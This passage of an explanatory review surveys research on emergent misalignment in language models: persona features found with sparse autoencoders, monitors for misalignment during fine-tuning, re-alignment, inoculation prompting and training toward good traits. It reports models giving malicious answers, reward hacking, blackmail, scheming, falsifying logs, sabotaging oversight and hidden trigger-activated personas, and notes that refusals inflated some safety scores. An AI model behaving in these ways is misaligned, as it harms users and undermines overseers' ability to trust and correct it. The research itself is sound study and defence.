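- Steering towards it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering away makes them abstract and whimsical.

Many of the other helpful latents also involve advice or answers to questions. One is harder to explain, because it responds to obituaries and other sad news.

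Steering a good model towards the misaligned-persona latents makes it misbehave, and steering a bad model away from them makes it behave better. Restoring the helpful latents also makes a bad model behave better, but suppressing them in a good model often causes little or no misalignment. OpenAI therefore calls the misaligned-persona latents "active drivers" and the helpful latents "protective features".

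Part of this asymmetry may come from how the researchers chose the latents. They selected the helpful ones for their ability to repair misaligned models and the misaligned personas for their ability to corrupt the original model, so each group should look best at the task it was selected for. Wang and colleagues caution that this affects comparisons of how well the two groups repair models. But selection cannot explain all of the asymmetry, because the misaligned personas could be used both to corrupt the original model and to repair misaligned ones.

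The repair also doesn't prove that losing the assistant persona caused the misalignment. A strong push towards neutral, practical explanation might suppress malicious answers whatever their cause. The misalignment score measures malice, not accuracy, so a low score doesn't mean that a model trained on wrong health advice now gives correct advice.

### Tracing a bad answer to its latents

Model diffing requires two closely related models, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. It also tests only the latents that changed most, so it could miss one that changed little but had a large effect. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems by working backwards from a model's answers.

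They ask how much less likely a bad answer would have been if the model's activity along a latent's direction had been at its average level. Calculating this exactly for millions of latents would mean running the model again for each one. They therefore estimate it from the slope of the loss, a measure that rises as the answer becomes less likely:

attribution = −(g · d) × ((x − x̄) · d)

The first factor, g · d, is how fast the loss changes as activity along the direction d increases. The second is how far that activity is above its average, where x̄ is the vector of average activations. If the slope is −0.1 and the activity is 5 units above average, the attribution is 0.5. Returning the activity to average would raise the loss by about 0.5, making the answer roughly 40% less likely. The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays fairly constant between the two levels.

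A latent can score highly on a bad answer just because it helps the model write English or discuss the topic. The researchers therefore collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and calculated the difference between each latent's attributions on the two answers. For a model trained on wrong health information, they used 35 pairs and steered with the 100 latents that had the largest differences. Compared with the 100 latents chosen by model diffing, more of these latents could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

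The researchers repeated the test with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both experiments. Steering with it also had the largest effect, raising misalignment by 53 percentage points in the first and undesirable endorsement by 40 points in the second. Outraged political argument activates it, and steering towards it produces aggressive, inflammatory answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

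Surprisingly, one feature can make a model both hostile and too agreeable. This result also makes the toxic persona look less special, because which feature seems most important depends partly on how researchers select candidates.

### Control and necessity

Steering shows that a feature can control behaviour, but not that fine-tuning has to use that feature to make a model misbehave. The model trained on bad legal advice kept some of its misalignment when the researchers suppressed the toxic persona, so at least in that model, something else was probably contributing.

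A better test of necessity is to stop the features from growing during fine-tuning and see whether misalignment still appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. They first trained it on bad financial advice and used a version of OpenAI's method to pick a small set of latents that could both cause and repair misalignment. Then they trained fresh copies of the model on bad advice or insecure code, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

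total loss = usual loss + λ × penalty

For a latent linked to misalignment, the penalty is the square of any increase over its activity in the original model. If the latent's activity was 2 in the original model and is now 5, the penalty is 9. If it has fallen to 1, there is no penalty. For latents whose activity falls during misaligned training, the penalty is instead the square of any decrease. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

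Blocking these latents cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers increased by less than 3 percentage points. The models still gave the bad advice they were trained to give, scoring only about 4% lower on that task, but mostly stopped giving malicious answers on other topics. The latents came from the financial-advice model alone, yet blocking them also worked for the other datasets, which suggests that different kinds of bad data act through much the same features.

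This is stronger evidence than steering provides, because it shows that misalignment normally depends on these features during training. But misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to produce it through other features or layers. The blocked features are probably the easiest way for training to produce misalignment, but not the only way.

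The original search was also easier than most searches for a hidden problem would be. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject.

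The researchers also ranked latents by their activity on the training data, without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Two of the original ten strongest latents fell outside the top 1,000. This suggests that researchers could find candidate latents without knowing what had gone wrong, but the steering test still requires a known behaviour to measure.

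### Evidence from other models

Researchers outside OpenAI have found related features in openly available models. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* used a simpler method that doesn't need an autoencoder. It subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones to get a single direction. Adding this direction to a normal chat model misaligned it, and removing it improved the behaviour of misaligned models, including those trained on different datasets from the one used to find the direction. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI's result is a quirk of GPT-4o or of one autoencoder.

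*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) applies the autoencoder method to Llama and Qwen models and also reports features that grow stronger in misaligned versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses OpenAI's model diffing too, and cancels out changes that come from training on a particular subject. Its agreement with OpenAI is only partly independent, however. After ranking the features, the researchers selected them by hand and gave priority to descriptions that mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or sarcasm, which would tend to turn up misaligned personas.

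A shared direction has more than one possible interpretation. OpenAI proposes that the model takes on a bad character it learned in pretraining. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Training on insecure code lowered the models' consistency scores by 65% on average, much more than training on secure code did. The insecure-code models' ordinary answers to the test also differed markedly from the answers the original models gave when asked to play toxic characters. If fine-tuning had simply switched on such a character, the two sets of answers should have been similar.

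Li and colleagues found that misbehaviour weakens with distance from the training data, which is also hard to explain if one character has taken over completely. Both results fit better with a weaker version of OpenAI's account, in which fine-tuning strengthens features associated with bad characters by different amounts on different prompts, without giving the model a single stable personality.

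## Can the damage be caught early and trained away?

Wang and colleagues also cut one model's misalignment score from 17.7% to almost zero by training it on about 120 good examples. To detect misalignment that their usual questions missed, they looked at the toxic persona latent, the internal feature most strongly linked to the misbehaviour. It became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad. But later studies found that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its bad training data.

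### Re-alignment

Wang and colleagues misaligned a GPT-4o model using 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice, with four examples in each training step.

| Further training | Misalignment before | After 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 17.7% | 0.1% |
| Correct health advice | 17.7% | 0.5% |

The remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. The paper reports 120 secure-code examples, though 35 steps of four examples would make 140. OpenAI's announcement gives 30 steps, which matches 120. Either way, the repair took only about 2% as many examples as the damage. The researchers call this "emergent re-alignment" because good behaviour had spread from a narrow set of examples, as bad behaviour had.

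Training on health advice worked almost as well as training on secure code on the main score. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona latent stayed more active than before the bad training. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the damaged domain reverse the original training, while examples from another domain mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined during re-alignment, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps.

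The insecure-code model was a fairly easy case, because the models trained on bad advice had higher misalignment scores, around 60%. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

A test outside OpenAI suggests that such quick repairs can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The results at first looked even better than OpenAI's, because forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

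Length probably matters less for OpenAI's secure-code result, because its secure and insecure programs answer the same requests. It could matter more for the health advice, which looks nothing like code. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods and found that re-alignment only partly restored safety and often made models slightly less useful.

### The early warning

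When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, misalignment appeared on the usual questions only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5% bad data in either subject, the misalignment score was still 0%, but the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active. The latent was also more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests but scored 0% for misalignment.

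The warning is "early" in that it appears when only a small share of the data is bad. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the latent's activation rises before misbehaviour during a single training run. The latent may even have detected misalignment that was already there, since Dubiński and colleagues found some at the same 5% using code-like prompts, though with a different data mixture.

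To use the warning, a developer would need access to the model's internal activity, a sparse autoencoder and a set of latents that steering has linked to misbehaviour. Setting this up would take most of the work, but the developer could reuse the autoencoder and the latents. After each fine-tuning run, the developer would compare the latents' activity before and after, which is quick because nobody has to generate and grade thousands of answers. The developer would also need to use training runs with known outcomes to decide how large an increase should trigger an alarm.

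The latents distinguished good models from bad ones better on questions designed to draw out misalignment than on ordinary instructions, so the method works best when the developer already has some idea what to look for.

### False alarms

The latent had a perfect record on OpenAI's code and advice models, but developers can't infer from this how often it would flag a model during ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues don't estimate that rate.

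Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured false alarms for similar monitors on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their own monitor tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they found a direction in the model's activity by comparing prompts that tell the model to show the trait with prompts that tell it to show the opposite. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model's activity had moved along each direction. A predictor fitted to earlier training runs then estimated the misalignment rate from these seven measurements.

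They tested the monitors on 468 versions of the models saved during training on three new datasets. They counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 versions met that definition.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms among safe versions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
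| A sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The third row is not a direct test of OpenAI's method. Nghiem and colleagues trained their own autoencoders and gave the predictor the overall change in their latents, whereas OpenAI watched a few latents that it had tested by steering. Still, the result shows that an autoencoder alone isn't enough for a good alarm.

Nearly half the versions in this test were dangerous, but the share would presumably be much lower in ordinary development. If it were one in 100, the "evil" direction would raise about 26 false alarms for every real one, and the seven-trait monitor would raise about two. The monitor's figure may be too pessimistic, because all five of its false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous.

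The monitor rarely gave advance warning. It raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same measurement in 16, and afterwards in the other four. Developers would mainly use it to decide when to run more expensive tests.

The monitor also had to be recalibrated for new conditions. On a larger Qwen model, the version calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous case, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. When training began from a model that was already misaligned, even recalibration did not make the monitor reliable. This is a serious limitation for a developer who starts from a model with an unknown history.

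### Other possible fixes

A developer can also change the training data or the model's internal activity. The table gives results for the main options on ordinary test questions, but it doesn't rank the options because the results come from different models and tests.

| Fix | When it acts | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Before training | 0% misalignment with 5% bad data left in | Someone must recognize the bad data |
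| Inoculation prompting | During training | Almost no broad misalignment in three tests | The prompt must describe the bad behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | After training | 17.7% down to 0.1% | Some other misbehaviour lingers |
| Steering against the toxic persona | During every reply | Nearly complete after insecure code, weaker after bad legal advice | Up to 10% incoherent answers |
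| Restoring the assistant persona | During every reply | Below 1% in every misaligned model | Advice may still be wrong |

**Filtering.** The toxic persona latent might help developers find bad training data. Steering GPT-4o towards this persona makes it better at predicting wrong advice, so a developer could measure how much steering improves its predictions on new data and flag the data where they improve most. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.82 at identifying wrong advice from single examples and 0.91 when Wang and colleagues averaged over 6,000, so it is better at judging whole datasets than individual answers. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a similar proposal to compare training data with "persona vectors" for traits such as evil before fine-tuning.

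*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data across more topics made its effect worse, though it studied only one model. Developers therefore can't count on a variety of topics to weaken the effect of bad data that the filter misses.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appears late in training, after the model has learned the narrow task, so ending training sooner can prevent it. This helps when the developer wants the narrow skill, but is less useful when the narrow behaviour is itself the problem, such as giving wrong health advice.

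Steering worked best for OpenAI with the assistant persona, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer must apply it whenever the model runs. Making the change permanent could be difficult. In the model that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examines, no edit to the weights after training removed the tendency to misbehave.

**Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally picks up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

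They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The same approach worked on emergent misalignment. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets, including insecure code, the models learned the narrow behaviour with almost no broad misalignment. The instruction has to account for the behaviour, since a similarly worded prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection.

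In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against cheating on code tests. They added an instruction to hard-code the solution so that the tests pass. Anthropic has since begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiments.

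### Misalignment that returns

A repaired model might behave well only on the test questions. OpenAI tested its repaired models on the usual 44 questions, on a wider range of misbehaviour, and for their tendency to write insecure code. Its account of re-alignment doesn't mention testing them on the usual questions in a code-like format or after exposure to more bad data.

In the first of these tests, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When they added their instruction to answer in a code template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

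That is about three answers in 800, so most of the damage was gone. Mixing good data with bad had been much less effective, leaving a rate of 22.3% even when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. But the repair used more than 80 times as many examples as OpenAI's and still wasn't complete.

The conversations also differed from the insecure code, as OpenAI's health advice did. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad training changes both a model's general behaviour and its behaviour in contexts that resemble the training data. Later training on ordinary conversations could correct the general behaviour while barely affecting behaviour in those contexts. If so, secure code should repair the model more thoroughly than health advice, which fits OpenAI's finding that training on secure code left the model less likely to write insecure code.

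More realistic training can leave much larger gaps. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which models learned to reward hack and then received RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 of about 3,090 examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In most runs, the model then called itself Hitler nearly every time that sentence appeared in the prompt and almost never otherwise. Even the opposite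 instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona.

These effects were weaker in conditions closer to Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the original inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Including the reasoning behind the answers also helped in a DeepSeek model. Neither change eliminated the problem, and the researchers did not test full reinforcement learning.

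A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data would struggle to guess the right trigger. Examining the model's internal activity may narrow the search. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revive the behaviour produce internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did. A developer who wrote the inoculation prompt could use it to search for other triggers, but when bad data enters training by accident, there is no inoculation prompt to start from.

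## Can good behaviour be made to spread as widely as bad?

Training on good examples can repair a model that bad data has misaligned. In 2026, OpenAI published two studies of whether good behaviour can also spread through a model that needs no repair. In the March study, researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and found little benefit outside multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But in the June study, they rewarded a model for honesty, openness to correction and similar traits in realistic conversations, and it improved on 44 of 53 tests built independently of its training data.

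The June model also refused more requests, which explains some of its gains, and it improved less on conversations from real users. Even so, the evidence suggests that rewarding a model for good behaviour changes it more reliably than training it on text about good behaviour.

### Self-fulfilling alignment

Models may learn to behave like the malicious AIs in the science fiction and safety research they are trained on, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

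The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one model's documents the AI chooses well, and in the other's it chooses badly.

The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

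| Training text | Questions used to write the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| "Bad AI" documents added | 51% | 40% |
| "Good AI" documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The results in the first column overstate how far the training generalized, because Tice and colleagues had written about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in that column. The good documents also helped with the questions in the second column, which came from a textbook on AI safety and had no documents written for them. But these questions had the same two-choice format as the first set and covered similar dilemmas.

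The benefit lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad documents also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one.

Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only during midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the later training that shapes an assistant. A developer could therefore use the method without training a new model from scratch. However, the researchers did not use reinforcement learning, and their models were too small to test as agents. The good documents also did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

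### The March study: reading about good behaviour

OpenAI used the same documents to test whether the effect would hold in a stronger reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 good documents, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of bad documents. The third skipped this stage.

All three models then went through the same reasoning training, which was fine-tuning followed by RL on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have masked or amplified the documents' effect. The models ended up about equally capable in science and programming.

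On the multiple-choice questions from "Alignment Pretraining", the models ranked as expected, from those trained on the good documents at the top to those trained on the bad ones at the bottom. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The effect mostly disappeared in seven chat tests of behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging oversight and following OpenAI's published rules for its models. On five tests, the models with good and bad documents scored about the same. The model with good documents did better on a scenario that tempts an AI to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the one with bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

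In the third set of tests, the models worked as agents. Some tasks came from the evaluations OpenAI had used for its anti-scheming training, and others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model with good documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

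Both kinds of document seemed to help in chat. The two models trained on them scored at least as well as the third model on every chat test, and clearly better on the blackmail and well-being tests. OpenAI suggests that stories about AI behaving well or badly may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour from RL with fewer examples. The researchers admit they have no good explanation for cases where the bad documents worked better.

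The experiment can't rule out simpler explanations. The third model was not trained on neutral documents in place of the stories, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than its subject. Each kind of training was also run only once, and a second set of runs might have ranked the models differently.

RL had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as RL went on, even though none of the RL tasks were about safety. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. They tried only one collection of stories and did not check whether the documents had made the models better at recognizing tests.

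### The June study: rewarding good behaviour

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded good behaviour directly. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction or shutdown, and planning for what might go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations to test each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the replies. In one engineering conversation, a good reply would propose rolling out a risky firmware update in stages.

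The design resembles the March test of concern for well-being, which also covered 12 domains and asked about difficult tradeoffs. Such conversations were used to measure the effect of training in March and as part of the training itself in June.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One received OpenAI's standard mix of RL tasks, and the other received that mix with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. On new trait conversations, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406.

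They then used 53 evaluations that other researchers, inside and outside OpenAI, had built independently. These covered deception, reward hacking, harmful work by agents, health and mental health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

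A control model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly beat the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model did on seven. Practising on difficult ethical conversations was therefore not enough without rewarding the traits.

The model's other abilities did not suffer. It solved 30.5% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with the baseline's 23.4%, and it improved on graduate-level science. These gains make the alignment results harder to interpret. Some tests of health advice and factual accuracy reward knowledge as well as honesty, so a more capable model would do better on them even if it were no more honest. The reported error bars cover variation between test samples but not between training runs, so they don't show how much the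 results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

### Training on health alone

Training on wrong health advice had made GPT-4o misbehave on many other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried the reverse by using only health conversations for the 5% and testing the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, with an average gain of 11.3 points. It did significantly worse on one evaluation.

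The largest reported gain was on impossible coding tasks, where the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40%. Advising patients seems to have little in common with avoiding cheating on a programming test, so this is the best evidence in either study that good behaviour can spread to a distant subject.

The coding result may depend on the version of the test, though. In a separate check, the model trained in all 12 domains misbehaved on impossible coding tasks about as often as the baseline did, just under half the time.

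The health-only model improved by 6.8 points at avoiding deception in its chain of thought and by 4.3 points on questions about its own goals. On the general misalignment test, the closest counterpart to the earlier studies of bad data, it gained only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. The baseline already scored 84% on that test, so it had little room to improve, whereas GPT-4o had plenty of room to get worse. These results don't show that good behaviour spreads as strongly as bad.

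In another run, the researchers removed health and science from the trait conversations. The model still improved on health and mental health evaluations about as much as the model trained in every domain did, including on tests graded with criteria that physicians wrote.

However, that model had already been exposed to medical data. In a blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training. The trait conversations may only have taught the model to apply its existing medical knowledge more carefully, which would still be useful generalization.

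### How different were the tests?

A test can cover a new subject and still measure behaviour the model was trained on. For example, a model that learns to admit uncertainty in legal conversations will probably also do better on a test of deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits may account for much of a model's behaviour on tests that look unrelated.

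Researchers compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. A correlation of 1 between two evaluations would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The average correlation was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. A single common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. So alignment evaluations have something in common, but a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

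Scores on the trait conversations matched some of the other evaluations much more closely. Their correlation with DeceptionBench, an outside test of deception, was 0.84. This figure is uncertain because it comes from so few models, all from one company, but it suggests that some of the 53 evaluations were more similar to the training data than you would expect from their subjects.

The grading was more independent. Training rewarded the model for meeting the criteria attached to each conversation, while the evaluations used many different formats and graders. Learning what one grader rewards would not explain gains on both physicians' criteria and coding tasks.

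### Refusals and real conversations

A model can also do well on many safety tests by refusing. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on questions that neither had refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. But seven of the 20 measured the trained traits themselves, and those had the largest gains, averaging about 20 points. The average gain on the other 13 was about 6 points.

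| Evaluation | Baseline | Trait-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 | +0.218 |
| Deceptive tool use | 0.050 | 0.122 | +0.072 |
| Following OpenAI's rules | 0.792 | 0.808 | +0.016 |
| Anti-scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 | +0.002 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 0.613 | 0.610 | −0.003 |

Refusal can't explain the coding result, since both models rarely refused those tasks. It may explain most of the improvement on scheming and on deception in the chain of thought, where the difference between the models vanished. Refusing is sometimes the right response to such a test, but it is little evidence of whether the model would be honest while doing the work.

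Evaluation awareness, which had complicated the anti-scheming results, is harder to rule out. The researchers looked at the 16 evaluations built from real, privacy-protected user data, since these look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations works out to about 11.5 points.

The smaller gain might reflect evaluation awareness, or the evaluations may have left less room to improve. OpenAI's anti-scheming training had also worked better in constructed scenarios than in realistic chats. In both cases, the improvement in realistic conversations is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

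### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues use the term "persistence" for how well good behaviour survives attempts to undo it. In their first test, they began each conversation with instructions to adopt a certain character. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health evaluations.

| Character in the prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
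| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives forbidden mental health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful characters lowered the trait-trained model's scores much less than the other model's, while the helpful one raised both models' scores by about the same amount. So the training had not just made the model ignore its prompt. The experiment covered only three characters and one broad subject, which was also part of the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would resist a harmful character in coding or finance.

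The second test was harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model with no RL | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

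Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. If the trait conversations had caused this difference, they would be a valuable defence against emergent misalignment.

The comparison can't show that the traits themselves made the model harder to change, because the other model had received no RL. The trait-trained model had gone through a whole RL run, 95% of it on standard tasks, and any long run of that kind might have the same effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this. Their other experiments used a baseline that had received the same amount of RL without the traits. Fine-tuning that baseline on the same bad advice would separate the two explanations.

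The researchers point out that making a character harder to dislodge also carries a risk. If training entrenched a harmful character by mistake, developers would find it harder to remove.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in what the model learned from, how much of it there was, and what training came afterwards. Experiments at other organizations suggest that the amount matters least.

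In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about AIs that follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, and tested the models on cases where the principles conflicted.

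After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, a model followed it 90% of the time. But the rate fell to 13% when the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour the cheapest crew. Those examples were 2% of the set and contained no more than about 80,000 tokens. In chat, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Baines and colleagues saw the same pattern across several model sizes and with up to a billion tokens of documents, so training on more documents would probably not have made OpenAI's March experiment work. Documents can influence what a model learns from ambiguous training, but a small number of direct examples can outweigh them. Five per cent of an RL run is a much stronger signal than that 2%, which helps explain why the June method had such broad effects.

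Anthropic has found that training on documents can help under other conditions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic has written for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

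Two differences might explain this. The Anthropic documents explained why an AI should act in certain ways and described the character Claude was supposed to have, while OpenAI's described various fictional AIs. Anthropic's RL also rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced what the model had read, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

Including reasons also helped in Anthropic's conversational training. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues did at least as well with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on documents about its intended principles can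 change which values it learns from identical later training.

Training on documents seems less able to change what a model already associates with a behaviour than to add new associations. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat on coding tests without becoming more broadly misaligned. The model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after RL it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. When the researchers instead used documents to link reward hacking with new ethical views, the model adopted those views after learning to cheat.

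Tomek Korbak, lead author of OpenAI's March study, later worked with Tice's group on a more targeted use of midtraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), they used midtraining documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special mode, marked by an invented token, and then trained it on risky advice in that mode. Outside the mode, broad misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had seen the same token but not the documents. The method worked in a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably in smaller and larger ones, and ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall.

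OpenAI's two methods also faced different challenges because they were applied at different stages of training. The documents came before a long run of RL on mathematics and code, so their effect had to last through it. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues, training a model on documents about the charter raised how often it followed the charter by 34 points after fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after RL on the same ambiguous task. In June, by contrast, OpenAI rewarded the traits throughout the RL run and tested the model at the end.

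Anti-scheming training held up fairly well when OpenAI and Apollo trained a model further on code, so rewarded traits might last too. The direct test would be to give the June model and its baseline another long run of RL without the trait conversations, then measure how much of the difference between them remains.

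## Who has done this research since the team was dissolved?

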